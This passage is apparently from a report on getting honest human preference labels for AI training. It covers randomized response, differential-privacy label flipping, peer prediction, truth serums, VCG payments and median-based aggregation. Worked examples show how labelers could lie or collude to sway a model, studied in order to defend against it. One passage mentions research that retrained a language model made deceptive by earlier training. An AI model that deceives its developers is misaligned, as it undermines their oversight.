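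- **Prediction game.** Players privately predicted the result, rolled, and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but honest players win one time in six, so the surplus of reported wins shows how many people cheated. About 25% did.
- **Roll-a-six game.** Players won if they rolled a six. The website recorded each roll, which players could probably guess, and only about 5% cheated.

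The survey then asked some people directly whether they had reported honestly, and gave others one of three randomized versions of the question. In the forced-response version, respondents silently picked one of twelve fields on the screen and followed the instruction hidden behind it. In the unrelated-question version, the first digit of an acquaintance's house number determined whether they answered the sensitive question or a harmless one.

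The third version was the *crosswise model*, in which each person considers a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. They report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Since about one person in six has a mother with such a birthday, the model is mathematically the same as Warner's with $p = 1/6$. Its practical advantages are that nobody has to toss a coin or give a false answer on command, and that neither "same" nor "different" looks like the safe choice.

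None of the randomized versions gave more accurate answers overall than the direct question. In the prediction game, 10% of cheats admitted it when asked directly. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated question raised admissions to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the crosswise model, nearly 30% admitted it, but 10.7% of honest players were also classified as cheats. The resulting estimate was that about 15% of players had cheated, and roughly half of that came from people who hadn't.

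The randomized methods did worse in the roll-a-six game. About 70% of cheaters confessed when asked directly, and fewer confessed under each of the other methods, though these differences were at most marginally significant. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some people confessed because they thought the researchers could check, and that the randomized versions gave them a safe way to lie. Labelers who believe the developer already knows the truth could react similarly. The forced-response estimate of cheating was slightly negative, while the crosswise model's was about 8 points too high. The stakes were small and the question was unusual, so results might differ for false ratings. But the participants did paid online tasks, so they resemble labelers more than most survey samples do.

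Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found a simpler way to detect false admissions. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel about two things that almost none of them could have experienced, receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, an infection found mainly in Latin America. The crosswise model gave estimates of 8% for the organ and 5% for the disease, while direct questions put both at essentially zero.

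Careless answers inflate estimates of rare traits here just as they do in list experiments, and between 10% and 16% of the panel would have to choose at random to produce these results. Höglinger and Diekmann looked for the cause but found only partial explanations. For example, some people rushed through the instructions, and the harmless questions may not have had the expected share of yes answers. A developer could add a similar placebo question about something impossible, such as having rated answers for the company in 1995.

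Researchers had favoured the crosswise model because it produced higher estimates of bad behaviour, which they took as a sign of more honest answers. Walzenbach and Hinz showed why this inference is unsafe by asking residents of Konstanz, Germany, about something good but uncommon: whether they had given blood in the past year. People tend to exaggerate their good deeds, so a method that encouraged honesty should have lowered the figure. Instead, the crosswise estimate was 18.1%, compared with 11.1% when people were asked directly. If the direct answers were accurate, about 18% of people answering the crosswise question at random would explain the difference. If some people had falsely told the interviewers they gave blood, that share would have to be higher.

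These failures seem to conflict with the Mississippi vote, where randomized response came closest to the official result. This is probably because Rosenfeld and colleagues used a coin that forced people to say yes, the answer most people were willing to give openly. Nobody had to make a false confession, so the fear that John and colleagues identified didn't arise. Errors may also have cancelled out, which official totals can't reveal. Höglinger and Diekmann found this with a question about school qualifications, where the crosswise estimate was close to the truth only because false admissions and false denials were about equally common. In Mississippi, the 8% who wrongly said no to the practice question suggest a similar problem. The same mistake on the real question would have raised the estimated no vote, while opponents who hid their votes lowered it.

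### Estimating how many people disobey

A single survey can't distinguish a low true share from a lot of disobedience, because both reduce the number of yes answers. Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, solve this by giving two random groups different chances of a forced yes. They divide respondents into three types:

- a share $\pi$ who follow the instructions and would truthfully say yes
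- a share $\beta$ who follow the instructions and would truthfully say no
- a share $\gamma$ who say no whatever the instructions.

In a design without a forced no, the first type always says yes, and the second does so only when forced. If $f_i$ is the chance of a forced yes in group $i$, the share who say yes in that group is

$$\lambda_i = \pi + \beta f_i.$$

Two groups give two equations, and the difference between them gives $\beta$. Clark and Desharnais illustrate this with simulated answers from two groups of 500. When the chance of a forced yes was 75%, 346 people said yes, or 69.2%. When it was 25%, 127 said yes, or 25.4%. Then

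$$\hat\beta = \frac{0.692-0.254}{0.75-0.25} = 0.876, \qquad \hat\pi = 0.254 - 0.25 \times 0.876 = 0.035,$$

and the remaining 8.9% disobeyed. The true figures in the simulation were 86.4%, 3.7% and 9.9%. If the researchers had assumed that everyone obeyed, the first group would have given an estimate of −23% and the second about 0.5%.

The method doesn't show how many of the people who disobeyed had done the thing in question. The true share would be 3.5% if none of them had and 12.4% if all of them had, so a developer should report this range. With 1,000 people, the test detects 10% disobedience more than nine times out of ten. In *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, Musch applied the method to a web survey on tax evasion. More people admitted evasion than in a conventional survey, but the test still found that some people disobeyed.

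The method can't detect a more careful liar. Suppose a labeler has given false ratings, says yes when forced to, and says no when told to answer truthfully. Her answers look the same as those of an innocent person who follows the rules, so the method counts her as one. It also assumes that the two groups disobey equally often. That may be wrong, because a labeler who must falsely confess three times out of four may be more likely to refuse than one who must do so once in four.

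### Whether people trust the noise

In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*, Bullek, Garboski and colleagues (2017) studied how people react to different amounts of noise. They asked 228 people to imagine that Facebook would publish their answers to questions about drugs, sex and infidelity. Each participant used three on-screen spinners, which landed on an instruction to answer truthfully 40%, 60% or 80% of the time and otherwise on a forced yes or no with equal probability. The corresponding epsilons are about 0.85, 1.4 and 2.2.

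People trusted the noisiest spinner most and felt most comfortable with it. They barely distinguished between the 40% and 60% spinners, though the 60% spinner allows a much larger change in the odds. When they had to choose one for a final, very sensitive question, over three-quarters chose the noisiest. The least private spinner was more than twice as popular as the middle one, and several people who chose the least private one said they didn't like to lie. They seem to have understood the protection but disliked having to give false answers to get it.

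These results support showing people how much noise protects them, ideally with a picture of the spinner instead of a value of epsilon. They don't show that the noise makes answers more honest, since Bullek and colleagues couldn't check them. Participants were worried about their friends, whereas a labeler may be worried about the company that supplies the spinner. The company could record where an on-screen spinner landed. Clark and Desharnais note that some respondents may suspect researchers of manipulating the device, and Walzenbach and Hinz raise the same concern about web surveys. For a survey with few questions, a labeler could roll her own die at home, but the developer couldn't tell whether she had.

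### Adding noise to preference labels

A program on the labeler's device could randomize her answers, since rolling a die for each of several hundred comparisons would be impractical. She picks answer A or B as usual. The program keeps her choice with probability $p$, reverses it otherwise, and sends only the result. The *flip rate*, the probability that a recorded preference is the opposite of the true one, is $1-p$. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses this scheme with $p = e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$, the same relation between $p$ and $\varepsilon$ as before.

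If 70% of labelers prefer A and the flip rate is 25%, the recorded split is 60 to 40. The fitted reward gap shrinks as much as it did when ten people in a hundred hid their preference out of fear, but here the developer knows the flip rate and can correct for it. The developer can use Warner's formula to recover the 70% from the recorded 60%. When each comparison has only one or two labels, the developer can correct the training loss instead.

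Automatic flipping also avoids the problem that John and colleagues found. The labeler never has to give a false answer herself, so there is no instruction for her to disobey. But she has to trust the program. If the developer wrote it, a labeler who distrusts the developer has little reason to believe that it reverses any choices or that it doesn't also send the original ones. An independent organisation could write the program and publish the code, so that technically skilled labelers could check what it sends.

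Someone who tampers with the program gains influence, because the correction magnifies the effect of any answer that skips the random step, as it does for the people who always say no. Suppose a tenth of the labelers in the example above bypass the flipping and always send B. The corrected share for A falls to 58%, whereas it would be 63% if they had picked B every time and let the program work normally.

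The epsilon for a single label also understates how much a regular labeler reveals across all her answers. If she favours the same political side in 100 comparisons, about 75 of her recorded labels will favour it, and anyone who sees all of them can tell which side she favours. To limit the total epsilon to 1.1, the program would have to keep each label with a probability of only about 50.3%, so her labels would carry almost no information. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes this objection to randomized response when each person contributes many labels.

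Randomized response protects only the choice a person reports. That suits labelers who compare answers to public questions. But it gives almost no protection to a woman who told a chatbot about her drinking and then rated the reply thumbs-down, because the sensitive information is in the conversation attached to her rating.

### The cost to the model

Recent work suggests that the loss in model quality can be modest. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, developed PrivDPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that randomly strengthens or reverses the effect of each comparison during training. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with uncorrected label flipping, using about 161,000 dialogues that Anthropic collected. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the trained model ranked the two answers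 as the human had, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Uncorrected flips, ε = 1 | Uncorrected flips, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8 | 63.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2 | 64.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 59.0 |

At an epsilon of 1, which flips 27% of labels, PrivDPO lowered scores by 1.2 to 2.7 points. At 0.5, which flips 38%, it lowered them by 5 to 6. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to compare responses from models trained at an epsilon of 0.5 with responses from models trained with ordinary DPO. The private models won 40% to 49% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Correcting for the noise mattered more in larger models. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 55.5% with uncorrected flipping and 65.2% with PrivDPO. Most of these figures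 come from single training runs, and scores varied by about a point between runs in preliminary tests, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

PrivDPO as published would not reassure someone who distrusts the developer, because the developer holds the true labels and adds the noise during training. This protects labelers only from outsiders who study the finished model or its intermediate versions. But PrivDPO's updates have exactly the same distribution as those from randomly flipping labels on the labeler's device and then applying the standard correction to the training loss. A developer could therefore expect about the same quality without receiving the true labels, as long as the device randomized each label only once and kept the result.

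Two other recent methods also add privacy after the labels reach the developer. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply it only while fitting the reward model and prove that privacy adds a separate term to the usual statistical error. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) fits private reward models to real preferences and uses them to choose between responses to public prompts. The developer can then train on these synthetic comparisons instead of the originals. Both methods could limit the damage from a leaked model, but a labeler who fears the developer itself still has to rely on its promise of privacy.

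Adding noise on the device makes it harder to check labelers' work. With a flip rate of 25%, a careful labeler who agrees with a set of reference answers 90% of the time will appear to agree 70% of the time, and someone who clicks at random will appear to agree 50% of the time. The developer would need dozens of checks to tell them apart with any confidence. If it dismissed people after a few wrong labels, it would punish some of them for errors the program introduced and give labelers a new reason for distrust. The developer would have to account for the flips when setting its thresholds and explain this to the labelers.

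The method also doesn't help someone like the translator, who worries about what the model will do. The program would reverse a quarter of her false labels, and the correction would then restore their average effect, as it does for honest labels.

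## Paying for honest answers when no correct answer is known

Randomized response removes one reason to lie, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to tell the truth or to read the answers carefully. A developer could try paying people to do both. This is simple when the truth comes out later, as with a weather forecast. But nobody can look up a preference, so the developer has to set payments by comparing people's reports with one another.

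### Why paying for agreement goes wrong

The obvious scheme is to pay a bonus to every labeler whose answer matches the majority's. If 70 labelers in 100 prefer answer A, and everyone knows roughly how the others feel, the 30 who prefer B can earn the bonus only by lying. As more of them lie, the labels look more unanimous, and the developer loses the minority opinions that were already hardest to find.

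*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. If eBay paid her to agree with the next buyer, she would not report the bad experience.

Their numerical example also applies to AI feedback. Suppose that half of a model's answers are good and half are poor. Labelers find a good answer satisfactory 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. One labeler finds an answer unsatisfactory. The answer is probably poor, but there is still a 54% chance that another labeler found it satisfactory. If the developer pays her $1 for matching the other labeler's honest report, she expects 54 cents for lying and 46 cents for telling the truth.

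### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers when no correct answer is known. In Miller and colleagues' version, the developer turns each labeler's report into a forecast of what another labeler will report. If she says "unsatisfactory", the forecast gives a 54% chance that the other labeler says "satisfactory". If she says "satisfactory", the forecast gives 71%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other labeler's actual report. Since she really believes that the chance is 54%, she expects

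$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

for an honest report, and

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

for a false one. Honesty wins because the logarithmic score is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster does best when the forecast matches her true belief. She doesn't have to calculate anything. The developer can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive, or multiply them all to make honesty worth more, without changing which report pays best.

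The result depends on several assumptions. Honesty is a labeler's best reply only if the other labeler is honest too, so the method isn't strategyproof. She must care about her average payment and not about the risk. She and the developer must also start with the same beliefs, such as how often labelers like a poor answer. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these beliefs from past ratings, or asking raters for them before they see the product. If tastes differ systematically, the developer must also model the different types of rater. Past ratings are a poor guide if earlier labelers hid their opinions, because forecasts based on those ratings will reflect what people dared to say.

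### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, still assumes that respondents start with shared beliefs, but the developer doesn't need to know them. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will choose each option. The information score for an answer is

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average share that people predicted}},$$

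where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

If 40% of labelers choose B and the average prediction was 25%, everyone who chose B earns ln(1.6), or about 0.47. The other 60% chose A, for which the average prediction was 75%. They earn ln(0.8), or about −0.22. The minority does better because its answer was more common than people expected. An answer that 90% of people choose earns nothing if everyone predicted 90%.

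Honest answers have a higher expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the earlier example, a labeler who finds an answer unsatisfactory expects 46% of labelers to be dissatisfied, while one who finds it satisfactory expects only 29%. The dissatisfied labeler therefore expects the average prediction of dissatisfaction to be too low. If the group is very large and everyone else is honest, her expected information score is about 0.15 for telling the truth and −0.19 for lying.

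This reasoning fails for people who know they are unusual. A labeler from a tiny religious group may be sure that others have overestimated how many people share her views. The original proof also assumes an unlimited number of respondents, though later versions, such as one by Witkowski and Parkes, work with small groups.

Prelec helped to test the method on other scientists. *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) describes an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists about practices such as leaving some of a study's measures out of the published report. The researchers offered incentives for honest answers and asked respondents to judge how common each practice was and how honest others would be about it. They found that the incentives increased admissions, and that the increase was larger for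 practices that respondents considered harder to defend.

People have most reason to hide the least defensible practices, so greater honesty should produce this pattern. But there were no records to check the answers against, and the blood-donation survey showed that a method can raise reported figures without making them more accurate. The comparison also can't show whether people responded to the scoring formula or just to being told that honesty would be rewarded. Estimates of how common these practices are differ across later surveys. Fiedler and Schwarz, who used different wording and a different definition of prevalence, found that under 10% of German psychologists had left out measures, while Agnoli and colleagues found that 47.9% of Italian psychologists had.

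### Paying labelers to be careful

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study payments for preference labels. They assume that a labeler reads a share η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. When she reads carefully, she chooses a given response with the same probability as the population as a whole. The developer can't observe η, so it must estimate it from a sample of her work.

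One way to check whether a labeler is careful is to have an expert label the same comparisons and count how often the two agree. This works badly for close calls. If the expert and a careful labeler each have a 70% chance of choosing A, they will agree 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a labeler who is never careful. Another way is to show the labeler some comparisons twice and see whether she repeats her choices. The table gives the expected agreement under their model.

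| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Never careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close calls | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Repeat, careful labelers seldom waver | 99% | 89% | 50% |
| Repeat, careful labelers often waver | 75% | 70% | 50% |

On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 comparisons to judge one labeler with reasonable confidence. They point out that a developer who could afford that many expert labels could have the experts do the labeling instead. Checking labelers with repeated comparisons usually required fewer checks.

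In the second row of the table, a careful labeler is assumed to contradict herself only 1% of the time, as in their main calculations. This seems optimistic, given the PRISM participants who rated identical exchanges very differently. In the third row, the assumed rate is 25%, which makes repeats much less informative, though still better than an expert's opinion on close calls.

The developer then has to turn the results into pay. A bonus scheme pays a base salary plus a fixed sum if enough of the repeated labels match. A linear scheme pays in proportion to the share that match. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the developer can see η directly. With $n$ checks, the developer's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under the best bonus scheme and to $1/n$ under the best linear one, and no scheme can shrink it at a faster rate.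 Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 would therefore cut the loss to about 44% of its previous size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay.

The loss arises because labelers dislike risk. Even a careful labeler can miss the bonus through bad luck, so the developer has to pay her extra to accept the scheme. For a labeler who didn't mind risk, linear pay would achieve the ideal with any number of checks. These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from trials with paid labelers.

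The model covers carelessness but not strategic misreporting. A labeler who deliberately picks the worse answer every time will pick it again when she sees the same comparison later, so she collects the full payment. The contractor who told Cox about sabotaging comparisons could have earned well under repeat checks, except on the days when they chose at random. An expert might catch deliberate reversal when one answer is plainly better, but on close calls it looks like a difference of taste.

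### Charging people for their effect on others

Payments can also depend on how much a person's report changes the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as departments of a company, that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing its preferences. The developer then trains the model to maximize the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

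Without payments, groups usually gain by exaggerating. A group can claim to dislike its least favourite answers more than it really does, which moves the trained model towards the answers it prefers. Sun and colleagues therefore adapt a classic method from auction theory, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between a frank and a cautious medical chatbot, ignoring the penalty for drift. The frank model is worth $50,000 to the nursing department and $10,000 to the legal department. The cautious model is worth $20,000 to the nurses and $30,000 to the lawyers. The hospital chooses the frank model because its total value is $60,000, compared with $50,000 for the cautious one. Without the nurses, the lawyers would have had the cautious model, so the nurses pay the $20,000 that the lawyers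 lost. The lawyers pay nothing, because the nurses would have chosen the frank model anyway.

If the lawyers claimed that caution was worth $45,000 to them, the cautious model would win, but they would have to pay the $30,000 that the nurses lost. Caution is really worth only $30,000 to the lawyers, so they would gain nothing instead of the $10,000 they get by being honest. Honesty is the best choice for each group, whatever the others report.

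Sun and colleagues tested the idea with Llama-2 7B, an open language model, and two simulated groups. In one case, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In another, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the original text. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how far its preferences differed from the other group's. With the payments included, honesty gave the best overall result in every case they report.

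The method requires groups to be able to put a money value on a model's behaviour and be willing to pay it. The developer also has to know what model it would have trained without each group, which means one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can use versions of the model saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees that honesty is each group's best strategy. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the developer paying some groups.

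Labelers expect to earn money from their work, not to be charged for their opinions. A developer could pay each labeler a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on that labeler's reports. The method also works only when the developer maximises a sum of values, so it doesn't cover a developer who wants to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Some rules for combining answers limit exaggeration without payments, but they restrict what the developer can do with the reports.

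### People who care more about the model than the money

Peer prediction works for labelers who have no other interest in the result. For those who do, Miller and colleagues propose scaling up the payments until the gain from honesty exceeds that interest. In their example, an honest report earns on average only about 0.06 points more than a false one, so offsetting a $1 interest in the false report takes roughly $16 a point. A labeler's pay for a single label would then vary by about $14, depending on what another labeler reported. Averaging her score over several other labelers would reduce the variation. Larger payments may also lead labelers to spend more time on each comparison than it's worth to the developer.

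The translator who fears training her replacement has far more than $1 at stake, but one label changes very little. If she thinks a false label reduces her chance of losing a $40,000 job by one in a million, that label is worth 4 cents to her, and a payment that varies by about 50 cents would be enough to offset that. This argument assumes that she makes such a calculation, which the people training an AI in the ultimatum game experiments didn't seem to do.

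Charges based on a person's effect on others take her interest in the model into account, however strong. But she has to express that interest as a sum of money and be able to afford the charge. If she thinks no sum would justify replacing translators, she can't give an honest figure. A wealthy opponent could also buy more influence than she can.

Payment does even less to encourage honesty in someone who fears exposure, because paying her for an answer requires somebody to link it to her account, and she fears that link. If labelers trust an independent organisation, it could calculate the payments and give the developer only the total bill and the labels, with no link to individual accounts.

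### When everyone gives the same answer

In the peer prediction example, labelers could also ignore the answers and mark everything as satisfactory. Each would then score ln(0.71), or about −0.34, which is higher than the average of about −0.63 for honest labelers. This is also an equilibrium, because nobody would gain by being the only honest labeler.

Miller and colleagues describe a version in which one labeler's gain is always another's loss. The labelers as a whole then can't gain from empty agreement, though a smaller group might still profit at the others' expense. The Bayesian truth serum also discourages empty agreement. If everyone chooses A and predicts that everyone will, each labeler's information score is ln(1), or zero, which is less than honest labelers can expect. This advantage disappears if the developer gives prediction accuracy as much weight as the information score,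 because the labelers' scores then add up to zero whether they collude or answer honestly.

Newer mechanisms pay only for information. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use one in which a separate predictor estimates a participant's answer twice, first without seeing anyone else's answer and then after seeing yours. Your score is

$$\ln P(\text{their answer} \mid \text{your answer}) - \ln P(\text{their answer}).$$

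If everyone always says "satisfactory", a good predictor already predicts that answer, so each answer adds no information and earns no points. Honest labelers in the earlier example would average about 0.015 points, a small amount that the developer can multiply. Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that no other equilibrium earns labelers more than honesty when everyone shares the same starting beliefs.

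However, other equilibria can pay the same. If every labeler swapped "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", the reports would predict one another as well as before. Labelers are unlikely to do this by accident, and a few comparisons with an obvious answer would reveal it. The predictor must also reflect how people really answer. If it were still based on honest reports, always saying "satisfactory" would earn ln(0.71/0.65), or about 0.09, six times the honest average.

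Qiu and colleagues tested their method on language models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. They retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, and recovered most of its lost truthfulness even when the predictor had only 135 million parameters. This is good evidence that the scores can identify informative answers, but much weaker evidence about people, who may have grievances against the organisation that pays them.

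### When labelers share a suspicion

A group can settle on false answers without agreeing to do so. Suppose the labeler who finds an answer unsatisfactory thinks her colleagues are afraid of the reviewer and will say "satisfactory" 90% of the time, whatever they think. Under peer prediction, her expected payment is now about −0.64 if she tells the truth and −0.43 if she also says "satisfactory". The payment meant to encourage honesty now favors giving the answer she expects from her frightened colleagues.

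The other methods have similar weaknesses. Suppose that 30% of labelers prefer B, and everyone predicts this correctly. If another 20% secretly agree to choose B as a protest, B's share rises to 50%. The Bayesian truth serum then gives everyone who chose B a score of ln(50/30), or about 0.51, and gives the remaining honest supporters of A about −0.34. The protesters would lose some of their prediction score if they hid the plan by predicting 30%, but they could still gain overall.

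In the hospital example, suppose the legal department consists of two teams, each valuing frankness at $5,000 and caution at $15,000. If both teams claim that caution is worth $50,000, the cautious model wins. It would still win if either team's report were left out, so neither team pays anything.

A developer can make it harder for labelers to coordinate by comparing each one with people outside her circle, such as labelers at another company or in another country, and by not telling her whom she will be compared with. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately the best strategy when people start with different beliefs, if there are many participants and predictors and all their beliefs come from the same varied population. Comparing labelers with outsiders helps with a local rumour about one reviewer, but not with a suspicion that most labelers share. In that case,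 the developer would need some answers from people who don't share it, perhaps collected by an organisation that labelers trust more.

### Believing the payment rule

A labeler doesn't need to understand logarithms to do well under peer prediction, but Miller and colleagues state that she has to believe the developer will calculate her score as promised. A distrustful labeler may suspect that the developer will pay for agreement instead, or use low scores to decide whom to dismiss. If so, she will choose the answer she expects most people to give, as she would have done without the scheme.

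Practice may help more than explanation. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Nelson and Bessler in which people learned from training and feedback that honest reports pay best under a proper scoring rule. A developer could start with practice rounds that pay real money, and publish the formula, the forecasts it used and the anonymous report that determined each payment. Labelers could then check the arithmetic, but not whether the other report was real or the forecasts came from honest data, so an outside auditor would have to examine both.

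## Combining answers so that exaggeration gains little

A developer that can't charge people for their influence can still change how it combines their answers. Suppose five people are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale with no upper or lower limit, and their ideal values are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer takes the mean, honest reports give 5. The last person can get exactly what she wants by reporting 23, because

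$$\frac{2+4+5+6+23}{5} = 8.$$

The first person can likewise lower the mean to 2 by reporting −13. If both exaggerate, the mean returns to 5, and each has a reason to exaggerate even more. Limiting the scale to values from 0 to 10 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the last person could still raise the mean to 5.4 by reporting 10.

The median, or middle value, is also 5. If the last person reports 23, the median stays at 5, because she was already above the middle. If she reports less than 5, the median falls, which she likes even less. Nobody can gain by lying, as long as each person likes the result less the further it moves from their ideal. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to a 1980 paper by Hervé Moulin and note that no group can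 lie together in a way that benefits all its members.

### How RLHF counts votes

Training on comparisons amounts to using a voting rule, though developers rarely choose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that standard RLHF, given comparisons from people with different preferences, ranks answers in the same order as the *Borda count*. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her third. An option's total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters.

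The link exists because, when the Bradley-Terry model best fits the data, it predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had. If people compared every pair equally often, a higher reward means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each first place earns two points and each second place earns one. Red wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although three of the five people like blue best.

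The same scores could come from a lie. Suppose the two red supporters really put blue second and green last. Honest answers would then give blue 8 points, red 7 and green none, and blue would win. If the two red supporters claim to prefer green to blue, blue loses 2 points and red wins. When all five people compare every pair once, this takes two false answers out of 15, both favouring green, which everyone really ranks last.

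Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a *maximal lottery*. This rule always picks an option that beats every other option head to head, and if there is none, it draws at random from the strongest options. Blue would win because it beats both red and green by three votes to two, even after the lie. But the researchers chose the rule to make models respect majorities, and a theorem described below implies that some lies would still benefit the people who tell them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem.

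### Labelers who care about the finished model

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a labeler's payoff is the average reward that the trained model's answers earn under her true reward function. The developer wants the highest average payoff across all labelers. Each answer has measurable features, and each labeler has a weight for every feature, positive if she likes the feature and negative if she dislikes it. Her reward for an answer is the sum of each feature's value times her weight for that feature.

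One of their examples concerns MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off labeler. Suppose the two features are detail and warnings, and a medical chatbot must pick one of two answers and give it every time. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features. Answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warnings.

| Labeler | Weights (detail, warnings) | Return from A | Return from B |
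|---|---|---|---|
| First, honest | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second, honest | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| First, lying | 1, −1 | 0 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, the worst-off labeler gets 1/2 from A and 3/8 from B, so the method picks A. If the first labeler pretends to hate warnings, she seems to get nothing from A, so the method picks B. Her real return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second labeler's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The same lie also works against a method that maximises the labelers' total reward if the second labeler cares only about warnings.

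A single liar can do far more damage than this. In a simplified version of another of their examples, nine of ten labelers get 1 point each from answer A and nothing from B. The tenth gets nothing from A and 0.01 points from B. B also rhymes, which none of the ten cares about. The developer caps each labeler's claim at 10 points per answer, but the tenth labeler can pretend to love rhyme and claim all 10 for B. B then beats A by 10 points to 9, and the real total falls from 9 points to 0.01.

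Taking the median of the ten labelers' weights would help. Nine of the weights for rhyme are zero, so the median is zero whatever the tenth labeler claims. More data wouldn't help, because the developer has measured exactly what the tenth labeler chose to report. The limit of 10 points doesn't help either, since the other nine honestly reported much milder preferences.

### Why honesty can cost so much

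Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no training method can be strategyproof and still guarantee good results for every set of preferences. With $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, which is 2.5% for 40 labelers.

Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which dates from the 1970s. It concerns votes in which at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. If the rule involves no chance, it can be strategyproof only if it always picks the favourite of one particular voter, a dictator. The proof turns training into a vote of this kind:

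1. Treat each option in the vote as an answer that the model could give. Each labeler gets a reward of 1 from her favourite answer, just under 1 from her second choice, and almost nothing from the rest.
2. If the training method is strategyproof, then so is a voting rule that elects whichever answer the method picks.
3. By the theorem, the method must either follow one labeler or only ever choose between the same two answers.
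4. Suppose it follows the first labeler, whose favourite is A and whose second choice is B. All the others like B best and A least. The method picks A, for a total reward of about 1, when B would have given about $k$.

A method that only ever chooses between the same two answers can do even worse, because everyone may find both of them worthless.

Adding chance doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must choose at random among dictators and rules limited to two fixed options. If 40 labelers each have a different favourite, worth 1 point to them, and all share a second choice worth almost as much, a randomly chosen dictator gets 1 point and the other 39 get almost nothing. The second choice would have given them nearly 40 points in total. Rules limited to two options would rarely include that compromise if many answers could have been the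 shared second choice.

This is a worst case, and real labelers usually agree more than that. It also depends on letting people's preferences take any form. The theorem doesn't apply to the median of five numbers because preferences about a single number can have a simple shape. To use a median on a model with many features, a developer needs a similar restriction on preferences.

### The pessimistic median

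The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. The developer fits a separate set of feature weights to each labeler's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. It works out a margin of error for each labeler, which gives a range of weights that could plausibly have produced her choices.
3. It takes the median across labelers for each feature separately. Since each labeler's weights are uncertain, this produces a set of possible medians.
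4. It scores each model it could train using whichever of these possible medians is least favourable to that model. This is the pessimistic part.
5. It trains the model with the best of these worst-case scores.

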